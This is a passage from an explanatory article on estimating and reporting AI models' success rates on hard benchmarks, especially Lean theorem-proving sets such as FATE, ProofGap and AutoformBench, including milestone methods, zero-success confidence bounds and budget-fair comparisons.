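Their formula starts from the fact that the probability of writing a given answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The negative logarithm of a token's probability is its loss, and average loss is known to fall as a power of model size. If the loss on every token of the answer falls at the same relative speed, adding up the losses gives

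success rate ≈ exp(−c × S^(−α)),

where S is the number of parameters and c and α are constants to fit.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted the formula to each question separately, and predicted the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. Their most accurate prediction was for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where they predicted a success rate of 5.987% and the measured rate was 5.990%. Their other three predictions were off by 2%, 3% and 19%. The 2.4-billion-parameter model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest model used for the fit.

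They also used the loss on a reference answer for questions that the small models almost never solved. Computing this loss doesn't require sampling, but the loss can't replace sampling because it gives the probability of one particular correct answer. That probability is only a lower bound on p, since other answers may also be correct.

The method did not work on every task. On three of eight tasks with deliberately unnatural patterns, the smallest models had no success even at the cap. On the other five, success rates rose faster with size than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues also restrict PassUntil to tasks where random guessing fails, so it doesn't suit multiple-choice questions.

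For long proofs, the main obstacle is the compute required. At DeepSeek-R1's average output length on FATE-H, 100,000 attempts at one problem would take 1.7 billion tokens. If all of them failed, the evaluator would have an upper bound of 0.003% on the success rate but still no estimate of it.

### Starting partway through the task

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper approach in 2024, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They divided a task into *milestones*, intermediate steps that the evaluator can test separately. For each milestone, the evaluator starts the model as if it had already completed the earlier ones and counts how often it completes the next. With m milestones, the success rate of the whole task is

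P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₘ | Mₘ₋₁),

where each factor is the chance of completing a milestone given that the model has completed the one before.

Suppose a task has three milestones, each with a success rate of 10%, so the model completes the whole task once in 1,000 attempts. Estimating that rate with a standard error of 30% of its value takes about 11,000 attempts at the full task. Estimating each milestone's rate separately and multiplying the three takes about 300 runs per milestone, and each run covers only part of the task. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that the product never has a larger variance than a direct count when there are as many runs at each milestone as at the full task. The paper's formula for the variance of the product is an approximation, but the inequality also holds exactly.

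The product is biased, though, because it counts only successes that pass through every milestone in the prescribed order. Højmark and colleagues measured this bias on ten tasks for AI agents, such as following clues through a series of folders or working out who didn't give a present at a gift exchange. They used GPT-4o for most tasks and GPT-3.5 for the easier ones, and ran each full task 100 times and each milestone 100 times. They started the runs for later milestones from the agent's own successful runs instead of a human solution.

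When a full run counted only if the agent got every milestone right in order, the true rate was above the estimate's 97.5% upper limit on just one task. When only the final answer mattered, as it usually does in practice, this happened on seven of the ten. These are five of the tasks, graded on the final answer:

| Task | Full runs that succeeded | Milestone estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
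| Repeatedly doubling a number | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Calculating volumes of freon | 91% | 56% | 65% |
| Following clues through folders | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Debugging a program | 40% | 36% | 45% |
| Modifying a script twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Two of the seven misses were small enough to be due to chance (25% against a limit of 23.2%, and 76% against 75.3%), but most weren't. The bias should be larger on tasks that can be solved in more ways. In a large program with several bugs, an agent can often fix them in any order, but a fixed list of milestones covers only one order.

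The ten tasks are a poor test of the method for near-zero rates, because the agents completed nine of them at least a quarter of the time. On the exception, the script task, the estimate was 30 times too low. Even under strict grading, GPT-3.5 completed it once in 100 runs, against an estimate of 0.1%, though a single success could easily be luck. The success rate on the second milestone also depended heavily on the starting point. Only seven runs passed the first milestone, all with poor work. Continuing from those runs gave the 0.1% estimate, while continuing from a human-written solution gave 4.3%.

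Evaluators can learn from milestones without multiplying their success rates. Kung and colleagues gave the model an informal proof, in effect starting it at the second of two milestones. The score did not change, which suggests that the obstacle was writing the proof in Lean.

### Counting an expert's help

For tasks where the model can't get past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues had a human expert help. At each step, the model writes N possible continuations, and a program sorts them by the probability the model assigns them, highest first. The expert picks the first one that seems to make progress, and the model continues from there. Picking number i on the list counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help.

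The formula comes from information theory, where naming an item that has probability q takes −log₂ q bits. Phuong and colleagues assumed that the i-th continuation is the right one with probability 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list, because each equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and neighboring terms cancel. Converting the total number of bits back into a probability gives an estimated success rate of

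1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × …,

with one factor for each step.

Even if the expert always picks the first continuation, each step still counts as one bit, which halves the estimate. A 20-step task that the model always completes would therefore get an estimate of at most one in a million. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the agent completed the doubling task in 96% of runs, but the method estimated 0.4%, or about 1/256, which is the result of eight first choices in a row. The method estimated 0.8% for the script task, which had a 3% success rate, so it rated that task as easier than the doubling task.

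All ten estimates were too low, by factors of about 4 to more than 400. Højmark and colleagues used only three guided runs per task and left out those that failed, which should have pushed the estimates up. They also argue that no formula could convert the bits into correct success rates. Adding a trivial step to an easy task, such as printing a greeting at the end, increases the number of bits it needs but hardly changes its success rate. With enough such steps, an easy task needs as many bits as a hard one.

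The correct factor for a step is the chance that the model makes progress by itself, which can't be determined from the expert's choice. The factor for a single step can even be too high. If only one of 16 continuations makes progress and it is first on the list, the method uses a factor of 1/2, although the sample suggests 1/16. Counting the continuations that make progress would fix this, but the expert would have to read all of them at every step. Even the original method takes far more human work than testing milestones.

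### Scoring partial attempts automatically

Højmark and colleagues recommend borrowing from the statistics of rare events, where researchers have long estimated the chance of events such as structural failures by breaking them into more likely stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses one such method, *adaptive multilevel splitting*. The method needs a score that rises as a sample gets closer to the rare event, but it doesn't need milestones chosen in advance.

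The method starts with a large group of random samples. In each round, it discards the lowest-scoring ones, copies the survivors and randomly varies the copies. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survive each round. If half survive each time, ten rounds reach an event with a probability of about one in 1,000.

A suitable score is hard to find. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers the ideal one, the probability that an unfinished output will end in success. Before the model has written anything, this score equals the success rate p, so calculating it means solving the original problem. Training another model to predict it requires examples of success, and ordinary sampling produces only one per 1/p attempts on average.

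One could score a Lean proof by the number of lemmas that Lean has accepted. But a proof with nine of its ten lemmas accepted may still be far from complete if all the difficulty is in the tenth.

### Single steps and whole proofs on ProofGap

*ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests on a large scale whether step success rates can be multiplied to estimate the success rate on a complete exercise. It divides the written solutions to 3,015 exercises from Boris Demidovich's *Problems in Mathematical Analysis* into 26,116 steps, or *gaps*. Each gap is a separate Lean theorem that the model can prove using the facts established earlier in the solution. Models made eight attempts at each gap and eight at each complete exercise, with at most 8,192 tokens per attempt.

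The best of the three specialized provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, had a pass@1 of 26.60% on gaps and 2.17% on exercises. An exercise has 8.66 gaps on average. If the prover had a 26.6% chance on each gap, independently of the others, its success rate on an average exercise would be

0.266^8.66 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. The measured rate is some 2,000 times higher.

Part of the difference comes from using an average number of gaps. Under the same assumption, the prover would solve 26.6% of exercises with one gap and 7.1% of those with two, so a few short exercises raise the overall rate a lot. If 8% of the exercises had a single gap, they would account for nearly all of the 2.17%.

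Gaps also differ widely in difficulty. If the prover had a 26.6% chance on every gap, it would close 92% of them within eight attempts, but it closed only 35%. It must therefore close some gaps on nearly every attempt and most others almost never. If the easy gaps were scattered at random, few exercises would contain only easy gaps, and the estimate of one in 100,000 would still hold. But if the easy gaps were all in the same exercises, the prover would solve about a quarter of the exercises.

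The results suggest that easy gaps cluster. Goedel-Prover closed 44% of gaps about functions, limits and continuity within eight attempts, but only 20% of those about integrals that depend on a parameter. It closed an average of 75% of the gaps in the exercises it proved as a whole, compared with 29% in the others.

Goedel-Prover failed all eight attempts at a quarter of the gaps in exercises it had proved. Some of those failures may be bad luck, but they also suggest that some of its complete proofs didn't follow the textbook's steps. If they had, the prover should have been able to close nearly all the gaps. A complete proof can instead use a different argument, or a library theorem that makes several steps unnecessary.

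For stronger models, multiplying step rates gives much better estimates. This table uses a sample of 280 gaps and the 280 exercises they came from:

| Model | Gaps, pass@1 | Estimate for 8.66 gaps | Exercises, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 79.3% | 13% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.5% | 11% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.7% | 5% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.5% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
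| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 29.7% | 0.003% | 4.0% |

The estimates are rough because Xie and colleagues chose the sample to balance topics and proof lengths, so its exercises may not average 8.66 gaps. But the error clearly shrinks as the gap rate rises. A factor close to 1 changes little when multiplied by itself eight or nine times, while a factor of 0.3 gives a tiny product, so any clustering or shortcut has a large effect.

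For Claude Opus 4.8, the estimate is too high. A model working on a whole exercise has to find the intermediate steps by itself and fit the entire proof into 8,192 tokens. Both requirements lower the real success rate, while clustering and alternative routes raise it. The estimate for GPT-5.6-sol may be nearly perfect only because these effects happened to cancel.

Scores on gaps can also rank models wrongly. GLM-5.2 closed far more gaps than Goedel-Prover but proved fewer exercises. With eight attempts, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both closed 87.9% of the gaps, but GPT-5.6-sol proved 21.4% of the exercises and Claude Opus 4.8 proved 13.9%.

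When a model solves almost no complete exercises, the gaps it closes still give some information about its ability. Goedel-Prover closed at least one gap in 78% of the exercises it failed, and at least three-quarters of the gaps in 5% of them. Xie and colleagues found that standard Lean tactics could close 11% of all gaps without any language model, so a few closed gaps may show very little progress. Longer gaps distinguish models better. Five general models each closed at least 97% of the gaps whose reference proofs were at most two lines long, but their scores ranged from 11% to 66% on gaps whose reference proofs were 16 lines or longer.

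### When every milestone test fails

If a model fails every run at even one milestone, the product of its milestone success rates is zero. Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra on "Implement paper", a task with four milestones, and each model failed all ten runs at every milestone. Using a uniform prior for each milestone, the researchers calculated an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on either model's chance of completing the whole task in a single try.

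Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyzed this record without priors, extending the zero-success bound for a single task. They looked for all combinations of milestone success rates that give 40 failures at least a 2.5% chance. Among these, the product of the four rates is largest when they are equal, so

(1 − p)^40 = 0.025,

which gives p = 8.8%. The product is then 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. If the agent had instead failed 40 tries at the whole task, the upper bound on its success rate would have been 8.8%. The improvement comes entirely from assuming that the rates multiply.

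A deployed agent may try many times, and its chance of eventually finishing depends on what it loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count each try at a single milestone as one attempt, and ask how many attempts the agent can make before its risk of completing the task could exceed 1%:

| What a failure erases | What the agent needs to finish | Attempts covered |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | Four successes in a row | 169 |
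| Progress since a checkpoint halfway | Two in a row, then two in a row | 20 |
| Nothing | Any four successes | 10 |

When a failure erases all progress, the four successes in a row can end at any attempt from the fourth onward. With B attempts, that leaves B − 3 possible positions, each with a probability of at most 0.00602%. For B = 169, the total over 166 positions is just under 1%. This slightly overcounts, because a new run of successes can begin only after the previous run has ended. A computer-assisted proof that accounts for this raises the limit to 185 attempts.

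When the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can come in any of its attempts, so there are many more ways to finish. At a success rate of 8.8% per milestone, ten attempts give a 0.8% chance of completing the task, and 169 give more than 99.9%. The same kind of count gives the figure of 20 for a checkpoint halfway.

How much testing is needed also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. To show that a four-milestone task has at most a 0.01% risk of completion over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed tests if every failure restarts the task, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

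These bounds depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*, which is that the deployed agent's chance of passing the next milestone is never higher than in the tests, whatever has happened so far. The bounds also require that the agent can't skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route. Højmark and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt both of those conditions, since agents often got the right final answer without passing every milestone in order.

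A hidden common cause can also make the transport assumption fail when the average success rates are correct. Suppose an agent can complete all four milestones if it chooses the right software at the start, which it does 8.8% of the time, and none of them otherwise. If each milestone is tested separately, with a fresh choice of software, the agent passes each one in 8.8% of tests. But in deployment, an agent that has passed the first milestone must have chosen the right software, so it will pass the others too. It therefore completes the task 8.8% of the time, not once in 16,600 attempts as multiplying the four rates would suggest.

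The milestone tests can't detect this because they never follow one agent from start to finish. Evaluators could look for it on an easier task of the same kind by checking whether agents that reach a milestone on their own pass the next one more often than agents that start there.

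## How to report difficulty near zero

A score of 0% or 3% doesn't tell readers how many successes it rests on, how much luck could have changed it, or what the model was allowed to do. A report that covers those questions needs seven items:

1. The number of problems solved and the number of correct attempts, both as counts. Rounding can hide successes: a pass@1 of 0.0% is compatible with up to three correct attempts in 6,400.
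2. The number of correct attempts at each problem. From these counts, anyone can calculate pass@k for every k up to n and compare two models problem by problem.
3. The values of n and k. If some problems got more attempts than others, readers need n for each problem.
4. A confidence interval, and whether it applies to these problems or to a wider class, for which the uncertainty is greater.
5. The protocol and its cost in tokens, money or computing time, because both can change a score as much as a better model does.
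6. The result of the audit, including how many attempts ended in a timeout or software error, and whether the checker accepted a known correct solution.
7. Any estimate for more than n attempts, labeled as a forecast, with its assumptions.

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics, recommends similar disclosures and a count of excluded runs. It cites audits that found that many evaluations of AI agents leave out failed, errored or skipped runs, and that the rule for counting these runs can change scores substantially. With no successes, the score is zero under any such rule, but the upper bound on the success rate depends on how many runs are counted. If software errors spoil half of 64 attempts at a problem, excluding those attempts raises the bound from 4.6% to 8.9%.

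For estimates beyond n attempts, Singh and Singh propose a standard that separates direct estimates, identified ranges and model-based forecasts. With 64 attempts per problem, pass@64 is a direct estimate. For pass@1,024, an evaluator should report the identified range, which is the range of values compatible with the data. The evaluator can add a forecast from a fitted model, along with a test of that model on results left out of the fit. For example, one could fit the model to the first 16 attempts at each problem and compare its forecast of pass@64 with the actual score.

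The range is often too wide to be very useful. Singh and Singh simulated tests with 16 attempts per problem, using Llama-3-70B's success rates on programming contest problems. Their cautious method, which uses only the number of unsolved problems, typically gave a range of 10% to almost 100% for pass@1,000, when the true value was 28.7%. The range is still worth publishing because it shows how much a precise-looking forecast depends on the assumed model.

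### The two FATE results, rewritten

Here is an entry for o3 on FATE-X:

> o3 solved 0 of 100 problems, with 0 of 6,400 attempts correct (n = k = 64). The exact 95% intervals are 0% to 0.058% for its average success rate on these problems and 0% to 3.6% for its pass@64 on similar problems. It wrote whole proofs in Lean 4.19.0, up to 64k tokens each, without tools or feedback. The cost was not published, and there is no evidence that the checker accepts a correct FATE-X proof. The range for pass@1,024 on similar problems is 0% to 45%, and this report makes no forecast.

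The counts and intervals would be the same for the other seven models. The intervals are two-sided, so 0.058% replaces the one-sided bound of 0.047%.

The entry for FATE-H has more to report:

> With 64 attempts per problem, o3 solved 3 of 100 problems, a pass@64 of 3%. Of the 6,400 attempts, 7 were correct (1, 2 and 4 on the three solved problems). The exact 95% interval is 0.04% to 0.23% for its average success rate on these problems and 0.6% to 8.5% for its pass@64 on similar problems. The protocol was the same as for FATE-X, except that it used Lean 4.16.0. No human review of the seven proofs was reported. For pass@1,024 on similar problems, the range is 0.6% to 76%, and the forecast from a fitted Beta distribution is 8%.

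The counts of 1, 2 and 4 are reconstructed from the published pass@k scores. Seven successes are too few to meaningfully test the 8% forecast on held-out attempts.

### Difficulty depends on the system

Both entries reflect o3's performance under one protocol, not just the difficulty of the problems. Milletarì and Kundu treat a task's success rate as a measure of its difficulty for a particular agent and grader. They compare this to a school assignment, which has an intended level but is harder for some students than for others.

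In their data on 507 business tasks, Qwen3.8-27B failed all 20 attempts at each of 54 tasks. The version with further training solved 19 of those 54 at least once, although the two versions had almost the same pass@20. Some of the 19 may have been solved by luck, but they still show that a task can be possible even if one model never solved it.

The protocol can matter even more than the model. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026) tested nine models as agents on 341 Lean tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources, mostly lecture notes and textbooks. The agent gets a formal statement and a proof in words. It usually has to build definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks before it can prove the statement. It can run Lean, search Mathlib and spend up to $200 per task.

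On a selection of 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 in each of three runs. When Arnal and colleagues removed every tool for running Lean but kept the $200 limit, GPT-5.6 Sol solved four. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 36 to 38 with the tools and one without them. Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks, also made a large difference for some models. On all 341 tasks, lowering it to medium cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 201 to 114, while Claude Fable 5 solved 181 at both settings tested.

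Even so, models tested under the same protocol may largely agree on which tasks are hard. In 30 of the 36 pairs among the nine models, the higher-scoring model solved at least 95% of the tasks that the lower-scoring one solved. Results from all nine models therefore support the claim that a task is hard for current agents with these tools much better than results from one model would.

### What the human results add

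A human baseline can show that the problems are hard for people too. The algebraists Jiang and colleagues tested under a time limit solved 73% of their FATE-H problems and 21% of their FATE-X problems. But a report should give counts for human results as well as for model results, and Jiang and colleagues don't give the number of participants.

The percentages could come from as few as five people with five problems each, who would have solved 8 of 11 FATE-H problems and 3 of 14 FATE-X problems. The exact 95% intervals would then overlap, at 39% to 94% for FATE-H and 5% to 51% for FATE-X. If the participants instead covered all 100 problems in each part, the intervals would be 63% to 81% and 13% to 30%.

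The participants also wrote their proofs in words, not in Lean. A side experiment allows a closer comparison, because DeepSeek-R1 got the FATE-X problems in words and had to write only an informal proof. It got 43% right, about twice the participants' 21%. When it also had to write Lean, it got 33% right.

Jiang and colleagues also surveyed ten algebra and number theory professors, who compared unlabeled sets of problems from FATE, a standard textbook and an older Lean benchmark. All ten picked the FATE set as the hardest. The professors also rated 30 more problems, mostly from FATE-X. Seven judged them to be at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam, and three put them at the level of an excellent undergraduate.

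### Why an easier part helps

When several models score zero on a hard set of problems, an easier set can still distinguish them. Four of the models tested on FATE scored 0% on both FATE-H and FATE-X. Of the 150 problems in FATE-M, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 68, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 60, DeepSeek-R1 solved 52 and Qwen3-235B solved 24. Across all eight models, FATE-M scores ranged from 16% (95% Wilson interval 11% to 23%) to 63% (55% to 70%).

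Claude Sonnet 4's lead over Qwen3-235B is statistically significant no matter which problems each model solved, but its lead over DeepSeek-R1 might not be. If Claude Sonnet 4 solved all 52 problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved and 16 more, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.00003. If the two models solved entirely different problems, the p-value is about 0.17. Readers would need a list of the problems each model solved, not just the published percentages, to tell whether the lead is significant.

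A score on the easier part of a benchmark can't replace one on the harder part. Kimina-Prover solved fewer FATE-M problems than Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it solved two FATE-H problems and the other two models solved none.

Another option is to grade something other than the final Lean proof, such as the informal proof. DeepSeek-R1's informal proofs were correct 94.7% of the time on FATE-M, 71% on FATE-H and 33% on FATE-X, while its Lean scores did not differ between FATE-H and FATE-X.

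### Comparing scores at different budgets

An attempt by a large model costs more than one by a small model, so Jiang and colleagues' comparison of the five open models at a roughly equal computing budget, based on model size and output length, gives a different ranking. The numbers in brackets are the attempts that each model could make:

| Model | FATE-M, 64 attempts | FATE-M, equal budget | FATE-H, 64 attempts | FATE-H, equal budget |
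|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 62.7% | 41.0% (4) | 3.0% | 0.7% (2) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48.7% | 48.7% (64) | 2.0% | 2.0% (30) |
| Kimina-Prover | 36.0% | 28.0% (15) | 2.0% | 1.4% (9) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.7% | 11.3% (2) | 0% | 0% (1) |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.0% | 6.9% (5) | 0% | 0% (3) |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 leads at 64 attempts, but Goedel-Prover-V2 leads at an equal budget if the budget counts all of a model's parameters. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has 671 billion parameters and uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, while Goedel-Prover-V2 uses all of its 32 billion. If we count only the parameters in use, an attempt takes about the same amount of computation with either model, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 leads again. The full 671 billion still matter to someone who has to buy enough memory to run the model.

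Budgets vary far more between papers. *From Solvers to Research* lists published results on miniF2F, a set of 244 mostly competition-level problems in its test split, and warns against reading the list as a ranking. These are some of them:

| System | Budget per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leanabell-Prover-V2 | 128 attempts | 78.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 1,024 attempts | 92.6% |
| Kimina-Prover Preview | 8,192 attempts | 80.7% |
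| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 8,192 attempts | 88.9% |
| STP | 25,600 attempts | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 32 searches of 6,400 generations each | 63.5% |
| Seed-Prover | no fixed total published | 99.6% |

A few comparisons are still possible, because pass@k can't fall as k grows. Kimina-Prover Preview scored higher than STP with a third as many attempts, so it would presumably also score higher with the same number. But it leads Leanabell-Prover-V2 by only about six problems with 64 times as many attempts, so Leanabell-Prover-V2 might well overtake it if also given 8,192 attempts.

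The same caution applies when comparing benchmarks. Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 92.6% on miniF2F and 2% on FATE-H, but it had 16 times as many attempts on miniF2F. It could also correct its own proofs there, a mode that Jiang and colleagues turned off for FATE-H. FATE-H's graduate algebra problems are surely harder, but the gap between the two scores overstates how much harder.

A high score may also have cost far more than a slightly lower one. *From Solvers to Research* describes an October 2026 test called First Proof, in which experts graded solutions to ten research problems. The system ProofCouncil passed nine for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra, with one call per problem, passed seven for $36. ProofCouncil cost 52 times as much, and with only ten problems, its lead of two could easily be luck.

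Arnal and colleagues plot how many tasks each model has solved at every budget up to $200. They also compare costs on the 129 tasks that all nine models solved. Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved nearly the same number of tasks overall, 181 and 180. But on the 129 shared tasks, Fable 5 typically cost 8.6 times as much as the cheapest model, which was usually DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

### The 59 tasks that no model solved

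AutoformBench has the opposite problem from FATE-X, since its best model solves most of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 281 of the 341 tasks, and the next best, Claude Opus 5, solved 211. All nine models together solved 282, so the other eight added one task to Astra's total. No model solved the remaining 59, which are the tasks people are most likely to call impossible for current AI.

Each model attempted each task only once, so the statistical evidence about any one of the 59 tasks is weak. For a task chosen in advance, nine failures put an upper bound of 28% on the models' average success rate. Astra's single failure is consistent with a success rate as high as 95% for that model.

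Repeated runs suggest that luck explains few of the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash each had three runs on the selection of 72 tasks. Between them, they failed 63 times in the first run, and only three of those failures became successes in the next two runs. However, Arnal and colleagues didn't repeat the runs for Astra, the model most likely to solve any of the 59.

Persistence might help more than luck. Of the 1,369 failed runs in the main test, 1,327 ended because the model gave up, not because it ran out of money. When a model gave up before spending 10% of its budget, Arnal and colleagues usually told it to keep working. Astra tried to give up early on 13 tasks and then solved 12 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 received the same instruction in 134 cases and produced no proofs.

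Astra also used up its $200 budget on 21 of its 60 failed tasks, and at least 20 of those 21 are among the 59. The same model might therefore score higher with a larger budget.

The 59 unsolved tasks are also unevenly spread across subjects. Fifteen come from a course on elliptic curves, where the models together solved 12 of 27 tasks, and ten come from notes on Lie groups and Lie algebras. Astra solved all 25 tasks from a course on high-dimensional statistics. Different sources could have left many more or far fewer tasks unsolved, so the 59 don't show what share of advanced mathematics is out of the models' reach.

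Some of the 59 tasks might not be provable as stated, since none has an accepted Lean proof. An independent expert reviewed every statement, and Arnal and colleagues checked them again with the help of AI models, which makes errors less likely. They found that a formula printed in one source lacked two factors of one half, and they corrected it in the Lean statement, which every model would otherwise have failed to prove.
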